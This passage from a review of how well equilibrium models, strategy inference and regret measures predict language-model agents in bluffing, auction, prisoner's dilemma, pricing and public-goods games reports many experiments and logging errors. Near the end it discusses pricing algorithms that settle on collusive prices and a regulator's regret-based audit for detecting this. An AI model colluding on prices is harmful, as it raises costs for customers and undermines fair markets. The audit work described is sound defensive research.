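The two excluded models show a more basic danger in fitting to logs, which is that logs can contain moves the model never made. Pechon-Elkins and Chun limited every reply to 1,024 tokens, including hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini often reached the limit before answering and returned nothing. The software then silently entered a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5. This happened in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 bluffing rows and 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's.

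The false moves made the first version of the study wrongly appear to support equilibrium theory. In the last two rounds, the genuine replies had a bluff rate of 0.515, but the false moves lowered the recorded rate to 0.344 because they were claims of 1, which are never bluffs. The study reported that the models had converged to within 4% of the equilibrium rate, which it had calculated as 0.340 from payoffs the game didn't use.

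Bad data can also look like skilled play. In a separate sealed-bid auction, the software replaced unusable replies with a bid of half the bidder's value, which is the equilibrium bid. It did this for 89% of Kimi K2's bids, so the model appeared to bid perfectly even though most of its replies were unusable. In the bluffing game, the constant-rate baseline scored −0.039 for Kimi K2, close to the best possible score, because it was predicting moves supplied by the software.

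Removing the faulty rows doesn't fully correct the log, because the other players were responding to the moves in those rows. In the bluffing game, wins over the models that hadn't answered raised the other models' ratings by 43 to 176 points on an Elo-type scale. On that scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of games.

In deployed agents, substitute moves may be deliberate. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026) describes five agents that combined fixed economic rules with calls to Claude Sonnet 5 and made 3.1 million decisions in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games over 15 days. When the language model's output was missing, invalid or over budget, a fixed rule chose a legal move instead. A rival would want to predict these moves too, since they have real consequences. But a single λ fitted to all these decisions would describe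 a mixture of the language model and the rules, and that mixture could change whenever the model became slower or the budget grew.

### The same payoffs in different words

An equilibrium forecast depends on the payoffs, so describing the same game differently should not change it. To test whether the wording changes how models play, Pechon-Elkins and Chun had two of the models play against copies of themselves under three sets of instructions, with ten games for each. The first set used the original wording, the second read like an academic description of a mechanism, and the third gave little more than the payoffs.

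| Bluff rate with a value of 3 or less | Original | Formal | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.079 | 0.674 | 0.650 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.588 | 0.589 | 0.577 |

GPT-4o-mini bluffed about eight times as often under the new wordings, while Claude Haiku hardly changed. A constant-rate forecast from the original games would score about −1.74 on GPT-4o-mini's formal games, far worse than a coin flip. So the baseline that won the held-out test is just as vulnerable as the equilibrium models to a change that isn't in its inputs.

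We can't tell which part of the wording caused the change. Only the original instructions used the word "bluff" and gave an example of one. The two new versions also displayed the range of legal claims in each round, which may have drawn attention to the option of claiming more. The cause matters less than the size of the effect for someone forecasting a rival's agent, because the rival's instructions are usually private.

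The first version of the study mistakenly reported that reframing stopped the models from bluffing altogether, because the analysis looked for moves in a field that was missing from the logs of the reframed games and recorded the missing data as a bluff rate of zero. Before fitting a model, a forecaster should check a sample of recorded moves against the agent's actual replies, and treat missing data as missing.

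### Newer models

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in an uneven version of matching pennies. The experiment has no QRE fit, but its results allow us to check some of QRE's predictions. Row's payoff comes first, u is a base prize and k is a multiplier:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | ku, u | u, 2u |
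| **Bottom** | u, 2u | 2u, u |

In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever k is, and Column plays Left with probability 1/k. All six models instead played Top more often as k rose when they could reason before answering. At k = 8, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, similar to the 96% of people who chose it in an earlier experiment.

QRE predicts the direction of this effect but can't produce one as large. For k = 8, if both roles have the same λ, the logit equations give a probability of Top no higher than about 0.85 at any value of λ. If Row played Top more often than that, Column would rarely play Left, which would make Top less attractive to Row.

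QRE also errs because its predictions depend on the scale of payoffs. With a λ of 0.1 per dollar, the predicted share of Top at k = 8 is 0.84 for a base prize of $10, 0.60 for $100 and 0.51 for $1,000. In Foster's experiment, a tenfold increase in the base prize changed no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points. The prizes were hypothetical, which may be part of the reason. A forecaster could divide all payoffs by the base prize, but that assumes stakes don't matter.

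The difference between describing average play and predicting the next move is clearest at k = 2, where the payoffs give neither player a reason to prefer either action. As Row, the six models each chose Top about half the time, as both Nash equilibrium and QRE predict, but only because Foster listed Top first in half of the prompts. Google's Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, and the three commercial models each did so in 348 to 355 of 360. A forecast of 0.5 scores −0.693 on these choices. A forecast based on listing order would score between −0.15 and −0.07 for the commercial models and almost zero for Gemma 4.

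The models' reasoning helps explain why their choices were so regular. Foster read 68 of the replies at k = 4 and k = 8. In many of them, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then simply picked one action, for example the one with the higher probability. An agent's ability to solve for an equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that it will play one.

Gemini's replies looked more like limited-depth reasoning. As Row, it mostly predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would go for the large prize, and chose Right. No equilibrium allows such contradictory predictions, but they match level 1 for Row and level 2 for Column. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) likewise places larger models at higher levels, and finds that beyond some size their reasoning moves towards the equilibrium.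 Limited-depth models therefore seem worth testing on AI agents, as they were on people, though neither study scores them on held-out moves.

Repetition doesn't necessarily make the models harder to predict. In a separate task without an opponent, Foster asked them to choose between two letters with equal probability ten times in a row, and showed them their earlier choices. Five of the six models switched letters 80% to 99% of the time. They chose each letter about half the time overall, so a forecast based on those totals would do no better than a coin flip, but one that always predicted a switch would usually be right.

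The Nash equilibrium predicted some models' play much better when Foster gave them a random number generator. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in nearly every decision, and its choice frequencies differed from the equilibrium by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with the 1.9 expected from chance alone. GPT-6 Luna's frequencies were also fairly close to the equilibrium. Gemma 4 used the generator in 98% of decisions at k = 2 but in only 7% at higher values of k, and its average error was 19 points. Whether an equilibrium predicts an agent's play can therefore depend on which tools the agent has and when it uses them.

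Foster then checked whether an opponent could exploit the remaining patterns. He split the replies to each prompt in half, used one half to choose the opponent's best action, and measured what that action earned against the other half. Even with the random number generator available, opponents could earn about 4% to 14% more than their equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. The gain against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, was indistinguishable from zero. This method requires the opponent's payoffs and a count of the agent's past choices in the same situation, but not an equilibrium model of the agent.

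## Do they predict behaviour where agents can cooperate?

Equilibrium models that treat each round separately predict poorly when agents cooperate, because in these models every act of cooperation is a mistake. Models in which agents respond to each other over many rounds can explain cooperation, but they can explain almost any other pattern of play equally well.

### Cooperation as a mistake

The language models in the bluffing game also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for Pechon-Elkins and Chun. Row's payoff comes first:

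| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The models played 400 games of 15 rounds and could send each other a message before every move. The prompt showed the current round number but not when the game would end. Among genuine replies, the cooperation rate was about 95% in the first four rounds and 89% in the last five.

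A one-round logit QRE can't predict cooperation more than half the time in a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting always earns more on average. If the other player cooperates with probability c, defecting earns 1 + 4c and cooperating earns 3c, a difference of 1 + c. To fit two players who each cooperate 90% of the time, λ would have to be −ln 9/1.9 = −1.16, which would mean that agents prefer the worse action. Since λ can't be negative, the best fit is λ = 0.

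Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimated λ at zero for all six models with enough genuine replies, with a 95% upper bound of 0.002 or less for each. Their payoff index included a small bonus for future cooperation, which shrank towards the end. For most of the game, defecting against a steady cooperator still scored higher on the index than cooperating.

A λ of zero describes an agent that chooses at random, but GPT-4o-mini cooperated 99.5% of the time, which makes it very easy to predict. In the first version of the study, only Kimi K2 had a clearly positive λ, and most of its defections were moves the software entered when the model returned an empty reply.

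The forecast with λ = 0 is a coin flip, so it scores −0.693 per move. If an agent does cooperate 90% of the time, a constant forecast of 90% scores

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325.

For GPT-4o-mini, always forecasting 99.5% would score about −0.03. These scores are calculations rather than test results, because Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran their held-out test only on the bluffing game.

One-round models also recover the wrong payoffs from cooperative play. Suppose an observer knows that mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives 1, and cooperating against a defector gives 0, but doesn't know x, the reward for defecting against a cooperator. The observer sees both players cooperate 90% of the time. Under a one-round model, agents choose the better action more often, so 0.9 × 3 must exceed 0.9x + 0.1, which puts x below 2.89. If the true value is 5, the observer would wrongly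 conclude that the agent has little to gain from exploiting a cooperative partner. Methods based on regret have the same problem, since steady cooperators have high regret.

Some evidence also suggests that the cooperation isn't random error. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to a specific mechanism inside the model, although its prompt told the model to maximise its own cumulative payoff. λ measures only how noisy an agent's choices are, so it can't represent a consistent tendency to choose the action with the lower one-round payoff.

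### Too many equilibria

A one-round model leaves out the effect of today's move on what the other player does tomorrow. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another one, and that both players use a strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating expects to earn 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects now gets 5 in this round and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

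3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2.

With δ = 0.9, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 14, so cooperation is a best response even though defecting would earn more in any single round.

This argument fails if the players know which round is the last. They have no reason to cooperate in that round, so nothing they do in the round before can affect it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Pechon-Elkins and Chun hid the end of the game, so they don't treat the cooperation they saw as a departure from equilibrium.

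Cooperation is only one of the equilibria, however. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is, because cooperating with a permanent defector earns 0 instead of 1. The players could also take turns exploiting each other, which averages about 2.5 each, or cooperate in three rounds out of every ten. Patient players will keep to either pattern if the penalty for breaking it is permanent defection. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone, which here is 1 per round. Every cooperation rate from 0 to 100% in this game is therefore consistent with some equilibrium, so a forecaster who assumes equilibrium learns almost nothing about the rate.

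One possible repair is to apply QRE to whole strategies instead of single moves. Let δ be 0.9, and suppose each player chooses at the start between grim trigger and permanent defection. The row player's expected totals are:

| | Other uses grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

If the other player chooses grim trigger with probability g, grim trigger is better by 17g − 1. At λ = 0.1, the equilibrium value of g is 0.77, so the model now predicts a good deal of cooperation. But at λ = 10 there are three equilibria, one with g close to 1, one with g close to 0, and one in between. The Gambit software follows the path from λ = 0, which leads to the cooperative equilibrium. This is a convention for choosing an equilibrium, and the agents may not follow it.

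The convention can also pick the wrong outcome. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a stag hunt in which two players earn 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. When λ is zero, each player hunts stag half the time. Hunting hare then earns 0.5 more on average, so the path leads to hare, even for two agents that have hunted stag together in every round so far.

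### Recognising an agent's strategy

Another approach is to work out from the log which strategy an agent is following. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) considered four classic strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two are to always cooperate and to always defect. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if the payoff was high and switches if it was low.

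They generated artificial games from these strategies, with and without random errors in 5% of moves, and trained several classifiers to identify the strategy behind each record. A neural network that processes moves in order did best on the noisy games, with about 94% accuracy. They then applied it to ten-round games between language models and kept only the games in which it gave one strategy a probability above 90%.

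No language model had a single characteristic strategy. Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%), while always cooperating was the most common for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%). For Mistral Large, each of the four labels had a share between 20% and 30%. The paper's conclusion describes Llama as frequently defecting throughout, which doesn't match these figures.

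Huynh and colleagues did not use the labels to forecast moves, but the labels would help in some cases. The table shows what each strategy does if the other player defects in round 5 and cooperates in every other round.

| Strategy | Rounds 1–5 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperate | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
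| Win-stay, lose-shift | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| Grim trigger | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |

The four strategies are indistinguishable until round 6. A long record of unbroken cooperation therefore gives no evidence of how an agent will react when it is first betrayed, which may be what its partner most wants to know. When a game fitted several strategies, Huynh and colleagues counted all of them, so the shares they report depend partly on this rule. Their 90% threshold also removed games that didn't clearly fit any of the four strategies, and those may be the hardest to predict.

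If an agent plays tit-for-tat with errors in 5% of its moves, a forecaster who knows this gets an average log score of 0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05 = −0.199 per move, whatever the other player does. The constant-rate baseline scores −0.693 if the other player cooperates at random half the time, but it also scores −0.199 if the other player always cooperates, because the agent then cooperates 95% of the time. Knowing the strategy therefore improves on the baseline only when the other player's behaviour varies.

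A forecaster can get much of this benefit without naming a strategy, by counting the agent's moves separately after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. These counts give a cooperation rate for each outcome. All four strategies in the table, and always defecting, are special cases in which each rate is 0 or 1. Grim trigger, for example, cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after any other outcome.

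The same study tested whether the stakes matter by multiplying every payoff by 0.1 or 10. With a fixed positive λ, a one-round QRE predicts more defection as the stakes rise. Mistral Large did defect more at higher stakes, but GPT-4o defected more when the stakes were low, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern.

### Agents that infer each other's strategies

The agents may themselves be trying to recognise their opponents' strategies. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

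Each agent in the model starts with a finite list of strategies that its opponent might be using, and updates the probability of each as it sees more moves. In every round it draws one strategy according to these probabilities and finds the best plan for the rest of the game against it. Kang uses random draws because experiments suggest that language models don't reliably choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

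An agent that acts on a single draw from its beliefs loses little expected payoff once it is fairly sure of its opponent's strategy. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. This bound is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18 for beliefs of 90% and 10% on two strategies, and about 0.02 for beliefs of 99% and 1%.

Two agents that keep learning about each other can still settle down. A learner's complete rule, including how it revises its beliefs, is a fixed strategy because it assigns probabilities to the next move after every possible history. An opponent can therefore learn to predict it, even though the learner's behaviour changes from round to round. This idea comes from earlier work by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer.

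The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The opponent's true strategy must be on the agent's list. If the opponent is also a learner, that strategy is its entire learning rule, which is more complex than a strategy like tit-for-tat. The agent must eventually be able to identify the strategy from the moves, apart from differences that don't affect the best plan. Everyone must see all past moves, and the game must go on for ever. The theorem also excludes some games, including rock-paper-scissors.

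Even if all this holds, the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach or how long they will take. In the prisoner's dilemma, many cooperation rates remain possible. But Kang shows that agents that predict only the next move and choose the best immediate response end up in an equilibrium of the one-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. A forecaster would therefore need to know how far ahead the agents plan.

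Kang tested these ideas by having Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, play five games against a copy of itself. One was a prisoner's dilemma, and another was a Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. The other three involved sales promotions by rival firms, a helper whose beneficiary may shirk, and a seller who may pass off low-quality goods. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of continuing after each round from round 200 on. Kang ran each condition 20 times.

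The model used one of three procedures: choosing an action directly with its reasoning switched off, predicting the opponent's next move before choosing, or naming the opponent's likely strategy from a list. In the third, software then simulated future play against that strategy and picked the best plan. The table shows the share of play in rounds 190–200 that matched an equilibrium, given as a range across the five games.

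| | Direct choice | Predict next move | Infer strategy and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, payoffs known | 0% or 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperative equilibrium, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium, payoffs unknown | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| Cooperative equilibrium, payoffs unknown | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The single 0% in the first row is for direct choice in the game with the seller. In the two conditions with unknown payoffs, each agent had to learn its own payoffs from noisy rewards.

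Matching "any equilibrium" is a fairly weak test. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count, so two players who chose at random would match 50% of the time.

The cooperative results are more striking, but the prompt in those experiments included descriptions of the cooperative strategies and an instruction to expect the opponent to follow them. The results show that the planning procedure can carry out a cooperative equilibrium that someone has already selected, but not that agents would find one themselves or that two agents from different owners would pick the same one.

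The comparison between procedures is still useful to a forecaster. With known payoffs and the same description of the cooperative strategies, the same language model almost always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma under one procedure and never achieved mutual cooperation under the other two. A rival usually can't see which procedure an agent uses, but play in these late rounds was so regular that counting recent moves would have predicted nearly all of it.

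### Coordination in older and newer models

An agent may also predict its partner correctly but fail to act on the prediction. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found this with GPT-4, the strongest model they tested in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. The others were Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models, so the results describe systems from 2023 and earlier.

In their Battle of the Sexes, each player earned 10 if both chose its favourite option, 7 if both chose the other option, and nothing if they differed. GPT-4 played ten rounds with a simple program that alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two coordinated in half the rounds. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards but still did not alternate.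 It began alternating, also from round 5, when they asked it to predict first and then use the prediction to choose an action.

The coordination rate alone would have been misleading here, because GPT-4's rate of 50% is almost the same as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, yet its moves were completely predictable. In that equilibrium, each player chooses its favourite with probability 10/17, and the two coordinate 48% of the time. A forecaster who assumed that GPT-4 would respond sensibly to its own predictions would have been wrong every second round, while one who relied on a count of its past moves would soon have been right every time.

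In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Grim trigger would produce this behaviour, but so would win-stay, lose-shift, because defecting against a cooperator scores well. An opponent that defected twice in a row would distinguish them. GPT-4 did start cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that the other player might make mistakes, so one sentence that a rival would never see was enough to change its strategy.

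Newer models coordinate better in some settings. In Kang's Battle of the Sexes, two copies of Qwen 3.5 always chose the same option in the late rounds, even with reasoning switched off. But they had about 190 rounds to settle on an option, while GPT-4 had ten and faced a partner that kept switching.

Reasoning seems to matter in simpler games too. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a harmony game, in which cooperating is always each player's best action and gives the best joint result. Reasoning models cooperated in every round, as Nash equilibrium predicts. Models without reasoning often didn't, and they reacted to the other player's reputation, strategy and displayed emotions, none of which should matter in this game. When the researchers set reasoning effort to a minimum, the only reasoning model to defect was Claude 4.6, which did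 so in round 5 because four rounds of cooperation hadn't changed its partner's behaviour. It was apparently trying to influence its partner, which an equilibrium model of a single round can't represent.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* finds that models from different providers and generations have become more alike in competitive games but still differ in cooperative ones. A cooperation rate measured on one provider's model may therefore poorly predict the rate for another provider's model, or for the same provider's next release.

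## Do AI agents in fact learn with low regret?

Estimating an agent's payoffs from its regret works only if the agent has low regret. Some agents are mathematically guaranteed to have low regret, but language models are not, so researchers have to measure their regret. So far they have found that language models have low regret mainly in simple settings and adapt much less when an opponent or a market changes.

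### Which agents have a guarantee

Exponential weights and similar rules guarantee low regret in the long run, but Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, has no such guarantee in a game. A Q-learning agent keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. When several such agents learn at once, they can settle on actions that leave all of them with regret. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) found high regret among simulated Q-learning sellers whose prices had settled above the competitive level.

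A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it plays, so it can adapt only through its prompt, which contains the record of earlier rounds or its own notes about them. The transformer architecture allows low regret. In *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026) construct a two-layer transformer that runs weighted majority, a no-regret rule that follows several advisers and gives more weight to those who have been right more often. They also trained a small transformer on this kind of task, and it had lower regret than Qwen-3-14B and DeepSeek-V3, two far larger models that kept written notes between rounds.

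### The first tests on language models

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurements of regret in LLM agents, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each round, the model gave a probability for each action and then learned the loss each action would have brought. The prompt included the history of past rounds but didn't mention regret. The basic tests had two actions, with losses between 0 and 10 that varied randomly, linearly or in a wave from round to round. The models also played six standard types of game and 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. They never saw the payoff table, only what each of their own actions would have earned in past rounds.

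A no-regret learner's total regret must grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Park and colleagues tested for this in two ways. They counted how often average regret fell from one round to the next, and calculated how likely so many falls would be if each change were a coin toss. They also fitted a line to the logarithm of total regret against the logarithm of the number of rounds, and checked whether its slope was below 1.

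An agent can pass both tests without its average regret approaching zero, so passing them is weaker evidence of low-regret learning than it seems. Suppose an agent's total regret after t rounds is t + 1. Its average regret, 1 + 1/t, falls in every round, and the fitted slope is below 1, so the agent passes both tests even though its average regret never drops below 1.

The models passed in most settings, and GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than two standard no-regret algorithms, follow-the-regularised-leader and follow-the-perturbed-leader. Both algorithms favour the action with the lowest past losses, but the first hedges and the second adds noise. The table shows the fitted slopes for runs of 500 rounds, in which GPT-4o saw only each action's total past loss.

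| Losses | GPT-4o | Regularised leader | Perturbed leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Straight line | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Wave | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

A slope of 0.85 is sublinear, but average regret falls very slowly. If regret kept growing at that rate, halving the average would take about 100 times as many rounds, compared with about six times as many at a slope of 0.60.

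GPT-4 failed on two sequences designed to be harder. In one, the first action had the high loss in odd rounds and the second had it in even rounds. The high loss was between 9 and 10, and the other action's loss in round t was 25/t, capped at 10. A player who flipped a coin every round would have almost no regret, because the two actions have about the same total loss. A player who always chose the action with the lower total so far would do terribly, because that action nearly always has the high loss in the next round. GPT-4 had easily spotted the pattern in a version without the noise.

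In the other sequence, the environment assigned a loss of 10 to whichever action GPT-4 had given the higher probability, and a loss of 0 to the other. The two losses add up to 10, so the better fixed action has an average loss of at most 5 per round. An agent that gives its favoured action a probability of 0.8 has an expected loss of 8 per round, so its regret is at least 3 per round. Only an agent that stays close to 50–50 can avoid regret. On both sequences, Park and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grew in proportion to the number of rounds. A competitor that can tell which action an agent favours could deliberately penalise that action in the same way.

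The format of the history matters too. On a sequence that alternated for a while and then settled down, GPT-4 beat both algorithms when given every past loss, but did much worse than either when given only totals. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) compares history formats in repeated routing games, such as past payoffs and past regrets. An outside observer usually doesn't know what record the agent keeps.

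Park and colleagues also fitted GPT-4's choices with a quantal response model, in which an agent responds noisily to the sum of all past losses. On test data, the fitted model reproduced GPT-4's regret where it was low, but not on the sequences where GPT-4 failed to keep its regret low. A forecaster therefore can't count on a quantal response fit to work when the low-regret assumption is false.

To remedy this, they propose a new training objective called regret-loss. It trains a model to reduce its own regret on randomly generated loss sequences, with extra weight on the sequences where regret is highest, and needs no examples of correct decisions. For a transformer with a single simplified attention layer, they prove that the best solution is a version of follow-the-regularised-leader. Small transformers trained this way had low regret on both sequences on which GPT-4 had failed, although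 GPT-4 still did better in the random games. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) adds a version for swap regret. For full-sized language models, *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its own low-regret decisions.

### When an agent sees only its own results

An agent in a market usually learns only what its own action earned, so it has to try unpromising actions to find out about them. Language models can be reluctant to do this. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Gemma2 27B on such problems and found that 87% of its explanations were correct, but in 58% of those cases it chose the best action it had already tried instead of the one its reasoning supported. Reinforcement learning on the task lowered the regret of the 2B and 9B versions. In *When Greedy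 Wins* (2025), language models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks of only 50 steps reached about the same regret as classical algorithms over 300 steps. So two agents of similar general ability may differ a lot in regret if only one had this kind of training.

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a simulated market. Each model ran a shop against three simple pricing programs for about 79 rounds. In every round it offered each of 24 customers one of 125 versions of a product at a price of its choice. It then learned which shop had won each customer and with what offer.

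The best performer, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, earned $2,976, or 32% of what an oracle could have earned. The oracle knows every customer's tastes and every rival's current offer, and picks the best response for each customer in each round. External regret uses a much easier benchmark, the best single action kept for the whole game, so a shop could earn far less than the oracle and still have no external regret. The 32% therefore indicates how much room the models had to improve, but not whether their regret was as low as regret-based estimates assume.

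A no-regret guarantee also helped little in so short a game. Ahmed and colleagues tested EXP4, an algorithm with such a guarantee, and it earned $1,023, less than 16 of the 21 model configurations did. There were more product versions than rounds, so no shop could try every version on every customer.

The type of mistake an agent makes affects estimates of its payoffs. GPT-5.4 earned $266 with reasoning turned off and $1,936 with high reasoning effort. Without reasoning, 72% of its shortfall from the oracle came from losing customers it could have won at a profit. With high effort, 76% came from charging too little to customers it did win. An observer who assumed the high-effort version had low regret would probably underestimate its costs, since low prices look like a sign of low costs.

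Between rounds 31 and 40, the tastes of half the customers changed without warning. GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.5 had improved the most before the change, but more than 30 rounds after it, their win rates with these customers were still about 19 percentage points below their earlier peak. Gemini 3.1 Pro's win rate was 3 points above its earlier peak. The models recorded the losses in their notes within a few rounds. Each model that failed to recover then settled on one new explanation and kept adjusting its details. Opus 4.6 labelled one list of offers "ABSOLUTELY IDENTICAL, DO NOT CHANGE".

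### Agents that barely adapt

In some experiments, the models hardly changed their play. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) had GPT-4o bid in 15 rounds of sealed-bid auctions. In first-price auctions, the model's average scaled distance from the optimal bid was 0.2523 in the first five rounds and 0.2524 in the last five.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examines the internals of three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, to find out where adaptation fails. In one experiment, the models played two-action games against an opponent that chose at random with fixed probabilities. They saw the payoff table and all past moves, and had to reply with a single letter. The researchers fitted a simple linear formula, called a probe, to estimate the opponent's probabilities from the model's internal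 activations, then compared the model's play with the best response to that estimate.

The best response to the probe's estimate earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of 1,000 games. Llama achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice. The opponent's probabilities never changed, so one fixed action was always best on average, and Llama's expected regret was about two thirds of a random player's. A linear formula applied directly to the recorded moves estimated the opponent's probabilities nearly as well as the probe did, so a program that counted the opponent's moves and played the best response would probably have earned more than these models too.

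Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. When A was the best response to the estimate, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, they gave B much less. The models also became slower to update. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in the estimates with the change Bayes' rule requires. By round 10 of the two-action games, the correlation between the two had fallen to less than half its initial value, and for Llama the later changes were too small. Among newer models, GPT-5.4 mini largely closed the gap between its stated beliefs and its actions in two-action games, but the gap reopened in three-action games.

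*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft from June 2026, argues that a language model picks a depth of reasoning to suit the type of game and then keeps to it. It tests Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in 360 combinations of size, temperature and other settings. In one of the two games, four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays every player 0.4.

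A player who contributes a token gets only 0.4 of it back, so regret is 0.6 times the average contribution. People who played this game reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens per round, which reduced their regret, but the Qwen models' contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, depending on model size. The largest model did react to the others' average contribution when the prompt stated it, giving about half a token more for each extra token in that average. But at every temperature except one, it kept contributing in a round that the prompt identified as the last.

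Contributions that rise are not quite "static". High regret can also go with high earnings, as in the prisoner's dilemma, because if all four players contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens instead of 20. The results may not hold for stronger models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models from several providers, finds that these models do defect in the last round.

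A method that assumes low regret would misjudge the payoffs of a steady contributor. Suppose an observer doesn't know how much of each contributed token a player gets back. If the player keeps contributing half its tokens, the minimum-regret estimate is 1 instead of the true 0.4, because 1 is the only value at which the player loses nothing by contributing half.

### Testing regret from a seller's log

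In all these experiments, the researchers knew the payoffs. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test for when they don't. It would let a regulator check for collusion without seeing a seller's code. If a seller's prices are nearly the best response to market conditions, the seller isn't colluding. Colluding sellers do have regret, because each could earn more in the short run by undercutting the other. The test measures calibrated regret, which is another name for swap regret, and works as follows:

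1. In each round, the seller logs its price, its sales, and the probability with which its algorithm would have chosen each possible price.
2. The auditor estimates what each price would have sold by dividing the sales made at that price by its probability.
3. For every unit cost the seller might plausibly have, the auditor calculates how much it would have gained by replacing each price with a better one.
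4. The seller passes if this regret is low enough for at least one plausible cost.

For example, suppose an algorithm charges $10 with probability 0.9 and $8 with probability 0.1. Over 1,000 rounds it sells 270 units at $10 and 60 at $8. Dividing each price's sales by its probability gives an estimated 270/0.9 = 300 sales if it had always charged $10, and 60/0.1 = 600 if it had always charged $8. If each unit costs the seller $4, always charging $10 would have earned about $1,800 and always charging $8 about $2,400, a difference of $600. The algorithm charged $10 only 90% of the time, so replacing every $10 with $8 would have gained about 0.9 × $600 = $540. If each unit costs $6, both prices earn about $1,200 and the seller has no estimated regret.

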